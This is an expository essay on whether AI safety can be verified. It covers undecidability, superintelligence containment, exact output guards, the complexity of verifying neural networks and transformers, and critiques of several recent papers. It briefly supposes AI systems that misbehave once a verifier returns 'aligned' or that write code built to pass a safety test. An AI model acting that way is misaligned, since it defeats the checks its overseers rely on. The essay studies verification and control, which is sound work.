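The argument about the odd calculator relied on Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to report correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure, H, existed, it could be used to write a program G that reads the text of any program p, uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite of what H reports. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong about G in both cases, so H cannot exist.

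A problem is undecidable if no algorithm that always halts answers every case correctly. In the journal version of their paper (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues show that harm is undecidable in this sense. Let Harm(R, D) be a function that returns "true" exactly when running program R on input D harms humans. The program in their proof, HaltHarm, works like the odd calculator: it runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and does harm only if T stops. Therefore

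Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I.

Anyone who could compute Harm for all programs could solve the halting problem, so nobody can.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible, where containment means a controller that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. Their theorem rules out a controller that does this for all programs, but not a cautious one that blocks all harmful runs along with some harmless ones. They also have to assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, because otherwise the theorem about arbitrary programs would not apply to the machine.

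### Rice's theorem and systems that always halt

Rice's theorem extends the result from harm to every non-trivial property of what programs do, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Choose a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks it. For any T and I, build a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves exactly like q. The new program has the property if T stops and lacks it if T doesn't, so a procedure that recognised the property in every program would solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

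The theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not its text. A program can easily check, for example, whether another program's text contains a certain word. Amer and colleagues add that the theorem also doesn't cover whether a program performs a certain action within a stated number of steps, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

Melo and colleagues accept the general result. They illustrate it with an AI model that runs a proposed verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier returns "aligned". Their proposal avoids the problem by building systems only from provably aligned parts, and a finite set of these parts is enough to produce infinitely many aligned systems. They also require every system to halt, because a judge cannot assess the output of a system that never finishes running.

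Despite the title of Melo and colleagues' paper, halting alone does not make alignment decidable. Consider a program that, on input n, runs another program T for n steps, then prints a forbidden word if T has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, and it prints the forbidden word on some input if and only if T eventually stops. Deciding whether the forbidden word can appear, for every program of this kind, is therefore as hard as the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' argument works because they also fix the length of the input. With L bits of input there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker can run the model and the judge on each one.

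Their worked example is a simple function that forces an image classifier's confidence score to lie between 0 and 1. They have not yet applied the method to language models. They also point out that a system that always halts can still be misaligned, so halting helps people check alignment but does not guarantee it.

To apply any of these theorems to a deployed system, a critic needs three premises:

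- Nothing bounds the system's computation.
- The policy is a non-trivial property of behaviour.
- One procedure has to give the right answer for every system in a large class.

Most policies that people care about are non-trivial properties of behaviour, so the dispute is mainly about the other two premises.

### A fixed model as a finite table

A model with fixed weights, a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision performs only bounded computation. Schuurmans (2023) notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

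Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the window holds 1,000,000. Each position can contain any of the 200,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is

200,000^1,000,000 ≈ 10^5,301,030,

because the base-10 logarithm of 200,000 is about 5.30103. A checker could go through these inputs one at a time. For each, it would compute the next-token probabilities, follow every token the sampler might draw, and continue until each possible reply ended or reached the length limit. It would then test each reply against the policy. The inputs and replies are both finite in number, so the checker would eventually finish with the right answer, provided that it could test a single reply. It could also settle a probabilistic guarantee by adding up the probabilities of the forbidden replies to each input and comparing the total with ε.

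Nobody could run this checker, because it would need far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). But a problem is undecidable only if no algorithm could solve it even with unlimited time, and this checker could. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so showing that verification is infeasible requires an argument other than undecidability.

The question remains decidable even if replies have no length limit, as long as the system keeps only a bounded amount of text. With a deterministic sampler, a run longer than the number of possible states must return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has not performed a forbidden action within 2^m steps, it never will (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*).

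### One system or every system

Undecidability is a property of a family of questions, so it does not rule out a proof about one system, as the pocket calculator example showed. "Does this system satisfy this policy on every input in D?" is a single question with a yes-or-no answer. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, but it is difficult to find out which.

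*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws the same distinction in reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. It notes that although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems meet their specifications.

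Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. The choice of language is a weak objection, since engineers also write verified software in general-purpose languages. The range of inputs is a more serious problem, because a proof has to cover all of them.

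A proof about a single system can still be hard to find. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Pérez-Acle ran it up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut, as expected, but that does not prove it always will. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, yet nobody can currently predict its outcome. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore design the system with the proof in mind.

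### How tools and memory bring back unbounded computation

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a program can, given unlimited time and memory. Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete, which seems to contradict the finite table. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) explains that many of the proofs use a different model for each input length, with a longer context window or more precise numbers as the input grows. A company deploys a single model with a fixed context window and precision.

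*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with fixed parameters and precision can simulate any Turing machine (a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory), but only if its context window is long enough. The window serves as the memory, so fixing its length limits what the transformer can compute. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps.

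The software around the model can remove the limit. Cui and colleagues show that much depends on what this software does when the text outgrows the window:

| What the software does | Computation the system can perform |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | A fixed amount of memory, whatever the input |
| Slides the window along stored text, removing one token for each new one | Memory proportional to the length of the input |
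| Gives the system a tool that can run any program | Any computation |

An agent that repeatedly summarises its history therefore remains a finite system even if it runs for weeks, as long as it keeps only the summary and recent text. Adding storage that it can write to and read back changes this. Schuurmans showed that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, could simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to an external memory, with its weights unchanged. Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent made from finite-precision transformers, simple tools and a memory module can reproduce any Turing machine. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), the growing text serves as the memory, and the model needs to read only two symbols at a time.

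For practical purposes, an agent's computation is again unbounded if it can run without a step limit and keep adding to storage that it can reread, or if it can run arbitrary Python programs without a time limit. Physical disks are finite, but an agent that can rent more storage has no fixed limit that a proof could use. An operator can restore a limit by stopping the agent after 1,000 actions and capping the time and data that each action may use. It is then decidable whether the agent can violate a checkable policy within those limits. Melo and colleagues recommend a global step counter for the same reason.

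Undecidability can arise even for a single system if the agent is unbounded, because there is a separate question for each request. If a user can ask the agent to run any program and send an e-mail when it finishes, no procedure can predict for every request whether the agent will send one. A guarantee about all requests may still be easy to prove. For example, if the agent's computer has no network connection, the agent sends no e-mail whatever programs it runs.

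### When an exact guard exists

An operator who cannot verify a model may try to inspect its outputs instead. Amer and colleagues call a text generator full if it can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. They prove in Theorem 1 that a full generator has an exact guard, one that blocks all forbidden outputs and no permitted ones, if and only if the policy is decidable.

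One direction is immediate. If an algorithm can decide whether any string is forbidden, the guard runs that algorithm on each output.

Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard. Its decision may depend on the prompt as well as the output, so to use it on a string w we first need a prompt that can lead to w. We try all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the generator produces w. This search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard w and the prompt we found. Since the guard is exact, it blocks w exactly when w is forbidden. This procedure works for every string, so it decides the policy.

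If the policy is undecidable, every guard is also wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct it with a finite list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that never passes a forbidden string must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

Suppose a coding assistant's policy forbids programs that ever delete a customer's files. By the same argument as for harm, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do so. A guard that reads the code therefore cannot classify every program correctly if the assistant might write any program. A monitor could still block the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues also apply the theorem to messages that lead a reader to act harmfully, but only for an idealised reader who carries out every encoded program perfectly and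 without limits. They stress that this is not a theorem about human persuasion.

A deployed model with a length limit is not a full generator. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, there are about 10^5,301 full-length replies. The set of forbidden replies is therefore finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, as it does for a finite set of prompts. If the policy is undecidable, however, no single algorithm can produce the guard for every length limit. Someone may still be able to build a guard for one particular limit, but the theorem does not provide a method.

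The theorem also doesn't imply that guards make many mistakes in practice. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small δ > 0, some finite set of strings has total probability greater than 1 − δ. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden string, and it would wrongly block a permitted one with probability less than δ. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for every policy, although nobody may know which strings it should pass.

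A guard with a low average error rate may still protect poorly against attackers, who deliberately choose unusual cases. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that are attacks, σ is the chance that an attack succeeds and λ is the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of all attacks succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. The bound also holds for decidable policies, so there is reason to measure how well a guard withstands attack whether or not an exact guard exists.

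### Gödel, Trakhtenbrot and systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita combines Rice's theorem with two results from logic to argue that alignment is unverifiable for artificial general intelligence (AGI). One is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a verifier working in such a formal system will fail to verify some safe AI systems.

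Some systems are safe even though F cannot prove it. Consider a program that searches all proofs in F for a contradiction and does harm if it finds one. If F is consistent, the program is harmless, but F cannot prove this, because the proof would amount to a proof of F's consistency. This does not make safety claims about other programs unprovable. If a finite model satisfies a policy that a program can check, F can prove that it does. A complete record of the model's computation on every input is such a proof, although nobody could write it down.

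*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also uses results from Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The halting problem applies only if "sufficiently expressive" includes unbounded computation, so the conclusion doesn't cover a model with fixed memory.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem appears more threatening because it concerns finite structures. A structure here is a set of objects with relations between them, and it can describe a computer's memory at successive moments. The theorem states that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses a sentence that describes a program's complete run, from its first step to halting, on a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid fits this description exactly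 when the program halts. The grid can be as large as necessary, so this is the halting problem again, with unbounded hardware size in place of unbounded running time.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI would need a certificate covering all possible finite hardware, and uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem against Melo and colleagues because it rules out a general procedure for issuing such certificates. But many individual sentences still have proofs, even though no method works for every sentence. Even a guarantee covering infinitely many finite machines may have a short proof. For example, the column-by-column proof for the pocket calculator works for every number of digits, and so for infinitely many adding circuits.

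Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification has a similar gap. The main theorem is about programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety unless the system's behaviour eventually stops changing.

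A small example meets the theorem's conditions and refutes that conclusion. In this example, a program is safe if it returns a number on every input and never returns 0. The rewriting rule runs the old program on input 0 to get a number n, then produces a new program that returns 0 on every input if n is 1, and n + 1 on every input otherwise. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires. But a program that starts by always returning 2 will return 3 after one rewrite, 4 after the next, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and we can prove by induction that it never returns 0. We can therefore prove that one self-modifying program stays safe even if we can't predict the behaviour of all of them.

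Gumbau Mezquita also argues that developers cannot avoid this problem by having one AGI supervise another, because a supervisor that can fully audit a general system must itself be general, and so is equally hard to verify. This argument applies to a supervisor that has to judge everything the system might do, but not to a simple filter such as the one that deletes a certain word from every output.

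### Why no finite rulebook is complete

Pérez-Acle asks whether a gatekeeper can decide from the code alone which programs an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and each decision has to rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The results differ for three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
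|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A finite record of a forbidden action proves the violation, but a program that has behaved well so far may still misbehave at the next step. For the rule about secrets, even violations can be impossible to confirm, because a run that has published less than the other may have stopped or may only be slower.

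The proof that every sound rulebook is incomplete constructs a safe program that the rulebook misses. Given a rulebook for the first rule that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The rulebook cannot certify this program without making a mistake, so the program searches forever and never does anything forbidden. It is safe, but the rulebook does not certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking program. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with four simple checkers, the extra code came to about 940 characters.

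The theorem establishes only that no single rulebook clears every safe program. The abstract overstates this result when it says that "no safe program can be cleared for good". A program that returns a number and stops after two instructions is easy to clear, as the paper shows.

Such failures are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is weak evidence about code from AI systems, because a capable system might write a program specifically to pass the test.

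Pérez-Acle states that for the theorems to apply, the assistant must submit code in a general-purpose language with no fixed time limit, the rule must concern behaviour, and every decision must rest on checkable evidence. A time limit makes all three rules decidable, although a checker that is always right may then need about as long as running the program. A gatekeeper can also be useful without recognising every safe program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

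## Estimating how hard a finite model is to verify

If a deployed model has a fixed context window and a reply limit, whether it satisfies a checkable policy is decidable, but checking every input in turn is infeasible. A verifier that reads the weights might find a shortcut. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and several authors use its results to argue that no adequate shortcut exists.

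### P, NP, coNP and EXPSPACE

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A tractable verifier must run in polynomial time. The best-known problem that seems to lie outside P is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments to try, but checking whether a given assignment works is quick.

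NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any input make this model violate the policy?" is in NP because a violating input proves that the answer is "yes". coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Does this model satisfy the policy on every input?" is in coNP because a single violating input proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" answer has no obvious short proof.

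A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, which quickly translates any SAT formula into a case of the problem with the same answer. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. The definition of coNP-complete is analogous.

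EXPSPACE is much larger, and contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the problem's size. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, and this has been proved without assuming that P and NP differ.

### Turning a formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. A property sets linear limits on the inputs and outputs, and checking it means determining whether any permitted input produces an output within the output limits. If those output limits describe a violation, the network is unsafe when such an input exists.

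The reduction starts from formulas made of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation, and all the clauses must be true together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. If at least one term is 1, the number inside the brackets is zero or negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. A final neuron adds up the y values of all n clauses. Its output is n exactly when the assignment makes every clause true, so some input produces an output of n if and only if the formula is satisfiable. (Katz and colleagues use extra neurons to handle inputs between 0 and 1.)

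The network needs only about one ReLU per clause, so the translation is quick. Anyone with a fast verifier that was correct on every ReLU network could therefore use it to solve SAT quickly.

### A small transformer with an enormous shortest input

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a far worse result for transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. The paper studies hard attention, in which each position draws only on the other position with the highest score. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, because even a small one may accept only extremely long texts.

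The construction begins with a counter. Consider a transformer that accepts only texts of the form

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#.

At each # sign, attention retrieves the previous # sign, and the transformer checks that the four-digit binary number has gone up by one. It also checks that the first number is 0000, that the last is 1111 and that neighbouring letters follow certain rules. The shortest text it accepts has 16 blocks. With n digits, the shortest accepted text has 2^n blocks, while the transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of n.

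Bergsträßer and colleagues then let the counter restart each time it reaches the end, so each full count forms one row of a table. Attention can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the cell directly above, so the transformer can also check rules that link one row to the next. Such a table can record a computer's run, with each row showing the memory at one moment. The researchers choose a machine that counts in binary from all zeros to all ones in 2^n memory cells. The run takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, so the shortest accepted text has at least that many tokens.

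For n = 5, this is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion tokens, which is 4,096 times as long as Kimi K3's context window. If accepting a text counts as a violation, this transformer has one, but it can never occur in a deployed system with that window. The EXPSPACE result therefore depends on inputs having no length limit. It also depends on details of the attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that if every layer looks only at earlier positions and settles ties in favour of the leftmost one, the problem falls into the smaller class NEXP, where "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length.

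### What is left inside a fixed window

Suppose that every prompt must fit into a window of C tokens, and that a program can check a reply against the policy in polynomial time. If a model can violate the policy, a prompt and the sampler's random choices are a short proof of this, because anyone with the weights can run the model on them and check the reply. Deciding whether a violation is possible is therefore in NP, and verifying the model against a policy that allows no violations is in coNP.

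Verifying a finite model is much easier than solving an EXPSPACE-complete problem, but still hard in the worst case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of transformers that classify texts, finding an accepted text of bounded length is NP-complete if the bound counts at its full size towards the size of the input, and NEXP-complete if only its digits count. The size of a 1,048,576-token window takes only 21 binary digits to write, so a prompt that fills the window is exponentially longer than those digits. The first measure is the sensible one for a model such as Kimi K3, because the description of its parameters is already far longer than the window.

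*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) reaches a matching result for models that must not reveal protected content. With bounded prompts and no randomness, finding a leak is NP-complete and certifying that there is none is coNP-complete. So unless NP = coNP, no proof system provides a short, quickly checkable proof for every safe model. If a safe model has no short proof, searching with more computing power would not produce one.

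Random sampling makes the problem even harder. To decide whether the probability of a leak after one given prompt exceeds ε, a verifier may have to count how many of the sampler's possible random choices lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller show that certifying that this probability is at most ε for every prompt is complete for a class that combines coNP with this kind of counting. Counting is unnecessary if the probability is known never to be close to ε, because repeated sampling can check a given prompt with a small chance of error.

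They also identify models that are easy to verify. In the simplest case, one attention head with a fixed query reads the whole prompt, and the model outputs a forbidden token when

β + (b₁v₁ + … + bₙvₙ)/(b₁ + … + bₙ) > 0,

where β is a constant, bᵢ is the positive attention weight of the token at position i before normalisation, and vᵢ is that token's value. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

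b₁(v₁ + β) + … + bₙ(vₙ + β) > 0.

Each term now depends on only one token, so a verifier can find the worst token for each position separately. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 200,000, it has to evaluate only 200 million terms, even though there are 200,000^1,000 possible prompts. A huge number of possible inputs therefore doesn't by itself make verification infeasible.

Feng and Stiller extend the method to models whose earlier layers attend only to short stretches of text. But with two layers that attend to the whole text, certification can be coNP-complete again, even if each layer has only one head. Large language models have many such layers, so the fast method does not apply to them.

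### Agarwal's two theorems and the trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment has to hold over an open-ended set of inputs. In the first of two theorems, Agarwal uses Katz and colleagues' result and Rice's theorem to conclude that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. In the second, Agarwal concludes that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it has time for only finitely many queries, and some misaligned system will give the same answers as an aligned one.

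Both conclusions are that no verifier can have all three properties at once, so they are logically equivalent. Agarwal's claim of two independent barriers therefore depends entirely on the proofs.

Agarwal illustrates both with a classifier that has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given an input x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ ≤ 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. If a verifier queries no inputs in that range, both classifiers give the same answers, so a sound verifier must reject both, even though the first is aligned.

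A white-box verifier can read θ directly and compare it with 0.05, without making any queries. It is therefore sound, complete and tractable on the example meant to show that no verifier can be all three. Agarwal's definitions allow such a verifier because they give it the system itself and measure its running time against the size of θ.

Even a black-box verifier can judge every θ except 0.05 correctly with one query, at x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so the classifier is aligned. An output of 0 means that θ is at least 0.05, so the verifier rejects the classifier, which is a mistake only if θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that n queries can leave a range of aligned classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide that a sound verifier must reject. But that proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries, whereas a developer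 with a fixed policy knows the boundary beforehand.

The second theorem's proof assumes that the verifier's only evidence is answers to queries. This assumption holds for black-box verifiers and seriously limits them when models are complicated, because tests may fail to distinguish a safe learned function from an unsafe one. White-box verifiers can also inspect the weights, so they face only the computational barrier. If P equaled NP, coNP would equal P as well, and a white-box verifier could decide any linear property of a ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs soundly, completely and in polynomial time. For white-box verifiers, this contradicts Agarwal's claim that the second barrier would remain even if P equaled NP. The other half of the claimed independence between the barriers holds, because complete access to the weights does not make the NP-hard problem easier.

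That barrier is real for ReLU networks as a class if P and NP differ. Agarwal overstates it by applying it to every non-trivial alignment property. "The output on the input 0 is positive" is a non-trivial property of behaviour, yet it can be checked by running the network once. Agarwal does accept that models with fixed windows and finite precision fall under the hardness result, not Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita defends a similar trilemma and holds that checking one fixed finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes all of NP and coNP. For a strict policy that only forbids outputs, verification is no harder than coNP, by the argument from guessing a violation.

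Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that passes whole ranges of inputs through the network certified up to 49% of this square of inputs but failed at 64% and above. This shows at most that the method is incomplete, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact verifier only has to check the corners of the pieces inside the square. The network may also violate the property, since it reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. In that case, the method was right not to certify the whole square.

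### Yao's claims about checking and finding safe models

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of its supporting theorems states that verifying safety is coNP-complete if a model can compute any true-or-false function of its m input bits and must be safe on every input. Given a formula with m variables, Yao constructs a model that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The model is safe exactly when the formula is true for every assignment, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

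This result agrees with those of Katz and colleagues and of Feng and Stiller. Yao adds that it also holds for models that are allowed to fail on a small share of inputs, but the proof covers only shares below 2^−m. A formula that is false for a single assignment produces a model that fails on one input in 2^m, and that model would pass if the allowed share were 2^−m or more.

Yao argues that high-impact systems need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and that this puts any sufficiently complex system in the intractable region. But the proof covers this tolerance only for models with at most 29 input bits, because 2^−m is smaller than one in a billion once m, the number of input bits, reaches 30. A model that small has at most about 540 million inputs, so a computer could test them all. Tolerances larger than 2^−m may be hard to verify for other reasons, but this proof doesn't show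 that they are.

Another theorem states that the set of robustly safe ReLU networks has measure zero in the space of possible weights. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane, so randomly chosen weights would have no chance of being safe. The proof uses a safety margin, the smallest distance from any input to the boundary where the network's decision changes. It assumes that this margin varies continuously with the weights and that some small change in the weights reduces it. Yao concludes that there are unsafe weights arbitrarily close to any safe weights.

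If any network has more than the required margin, continuity implies that the set of safe networks has positive volume. For example, if the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, every sufficiently small change to its weights leaves the margin above 0.1. The network is therefore surrounded by a small ball of safe networks, which has positive volume. The language model that answers every request with "No" is also surrounded by such a ball, because "No" still has by far the highest score after a very small change to all its weights.

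Yao's simulation also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the limit of 1%. Yao cites this as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, but if the safe set had measure zero, the simulation would have found none. Rarity among random weights is also a poor guide to what training can find, since random weights almost never produce grammatical English either. A further theorem, which states that training will almost surely never reach a safe model, assumes as an axiom that the safe set is even thinner than measure zero requires. The continuity argument rules that out for any safe set containing a network that meets the limit with some margin.

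### The hardest models and the model in hand

Yao answers the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice by arguing that a capable system searches for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every input. But the worst case in a coNP-completeness theorem is taken over models as well as inputs. If P and NP differ, the theorem implies that no fast algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Attackers can choose the prompt but usually not the weights, so a company's model may happen to be quick to verify, and a proof for that model would cover even the most hostile prompts.

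SAT shows how large the gap between the worst case and a particular case can be. No existing solver can handle some formulas with a few hundred variables, yet solvers routinely handle industrial problems with millions. Katz and colleagues, who also make this comparison, checked prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. But their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, and it proved several properties, such as that a network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

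A problem in P can also be infeasible in practice. If an algorithm's running time were the cube of the number of parameters, it would be polynomial, and complexity theory would class the problem as tractable. On a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the algorithm would take about 2 × 10^37 steps, or 700 billion years at 10^18 steps per second.

Worst-case hardness still matters for language models, because there is little reason to expect them to be easy cases. Many industrial SAT problems come from circuits and programs that engineers built in orderly parts, and solvers exploit that order. Ordinary training rewards a language model for its outputs and does nothing to make its weights easy for a solver. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that verification tools have made substantial progress on feed-forward networks but still largely cannot handle transformers. Someone could also deliberately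 make a system hard to check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters for harmful prompts or outputs do not always exist.

It is therefore more realistic for a developer to use a sound but incomplete verifier than to count on a tool that quickly returns the right verdict for any trained model. The developer can also choose the model's architecture and training so that the verifier reaches a verdict more often.

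## Proving properties from the weights

A sound but incomplete verifier can use the weights to calculate bounds on the network's outputs for a set of inputs. If every output within those bounds satisfies the policy, the network satisfies it for that set. Otherwise, either the network violates the policy on some input or the bounds are too loose to prove that it doesn't.

### From intervals to branch-and-bound

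Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. So does the second, which gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but loose, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two ReLUs never being positive together.

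Splitting the inputs into two cases recovers the bound y ≤ 1. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₁ < x₂, the first is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole square, so the bound holds for every input.

Linear relaxation reaches the same bound without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never falls below 0 and never rises above (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end points. Therefore

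y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines keep x₁ and x₂ in the formula, so they can cancel.

Lines are still only an approximation. Suppose the policy requires that y never exceed the larger of the two inputs. The network satisfies this, but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where the limit is 0.5, the lines allow y to be as high as 1, although its true value is 0. After the split the proof is easy, because y is either x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed x₁, or x₂ − x₁, which cannot exceed x₂.

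Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first bounds the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to prove the policy holds, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases and bounds each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again, stopping if it finds an actual input that violates the policy. On a ReLU network this search always ends, because the network is linear once every sign is fixed. But 30 undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^30 cases, about a billion. A verifier that runs out of time can return "unknown" and remain sound.

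### What attention and softmax add

A feed-forward layer multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both of those vary with the text.

Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. At q = k = 0 their product is 0, but even the tightest linear bounds allow any value from −1 to 1. Splitting the ranges of q and k into smaller cases tightens the bounds, but it helps less than it does for a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split, because the product stays nonlinear after any number of splits. Halving both ranges creates four cases and reduces the largest gap between the product and its bounds from 1 to 1/4, so a verifier has to keep splitting until the bounds are precise enough.

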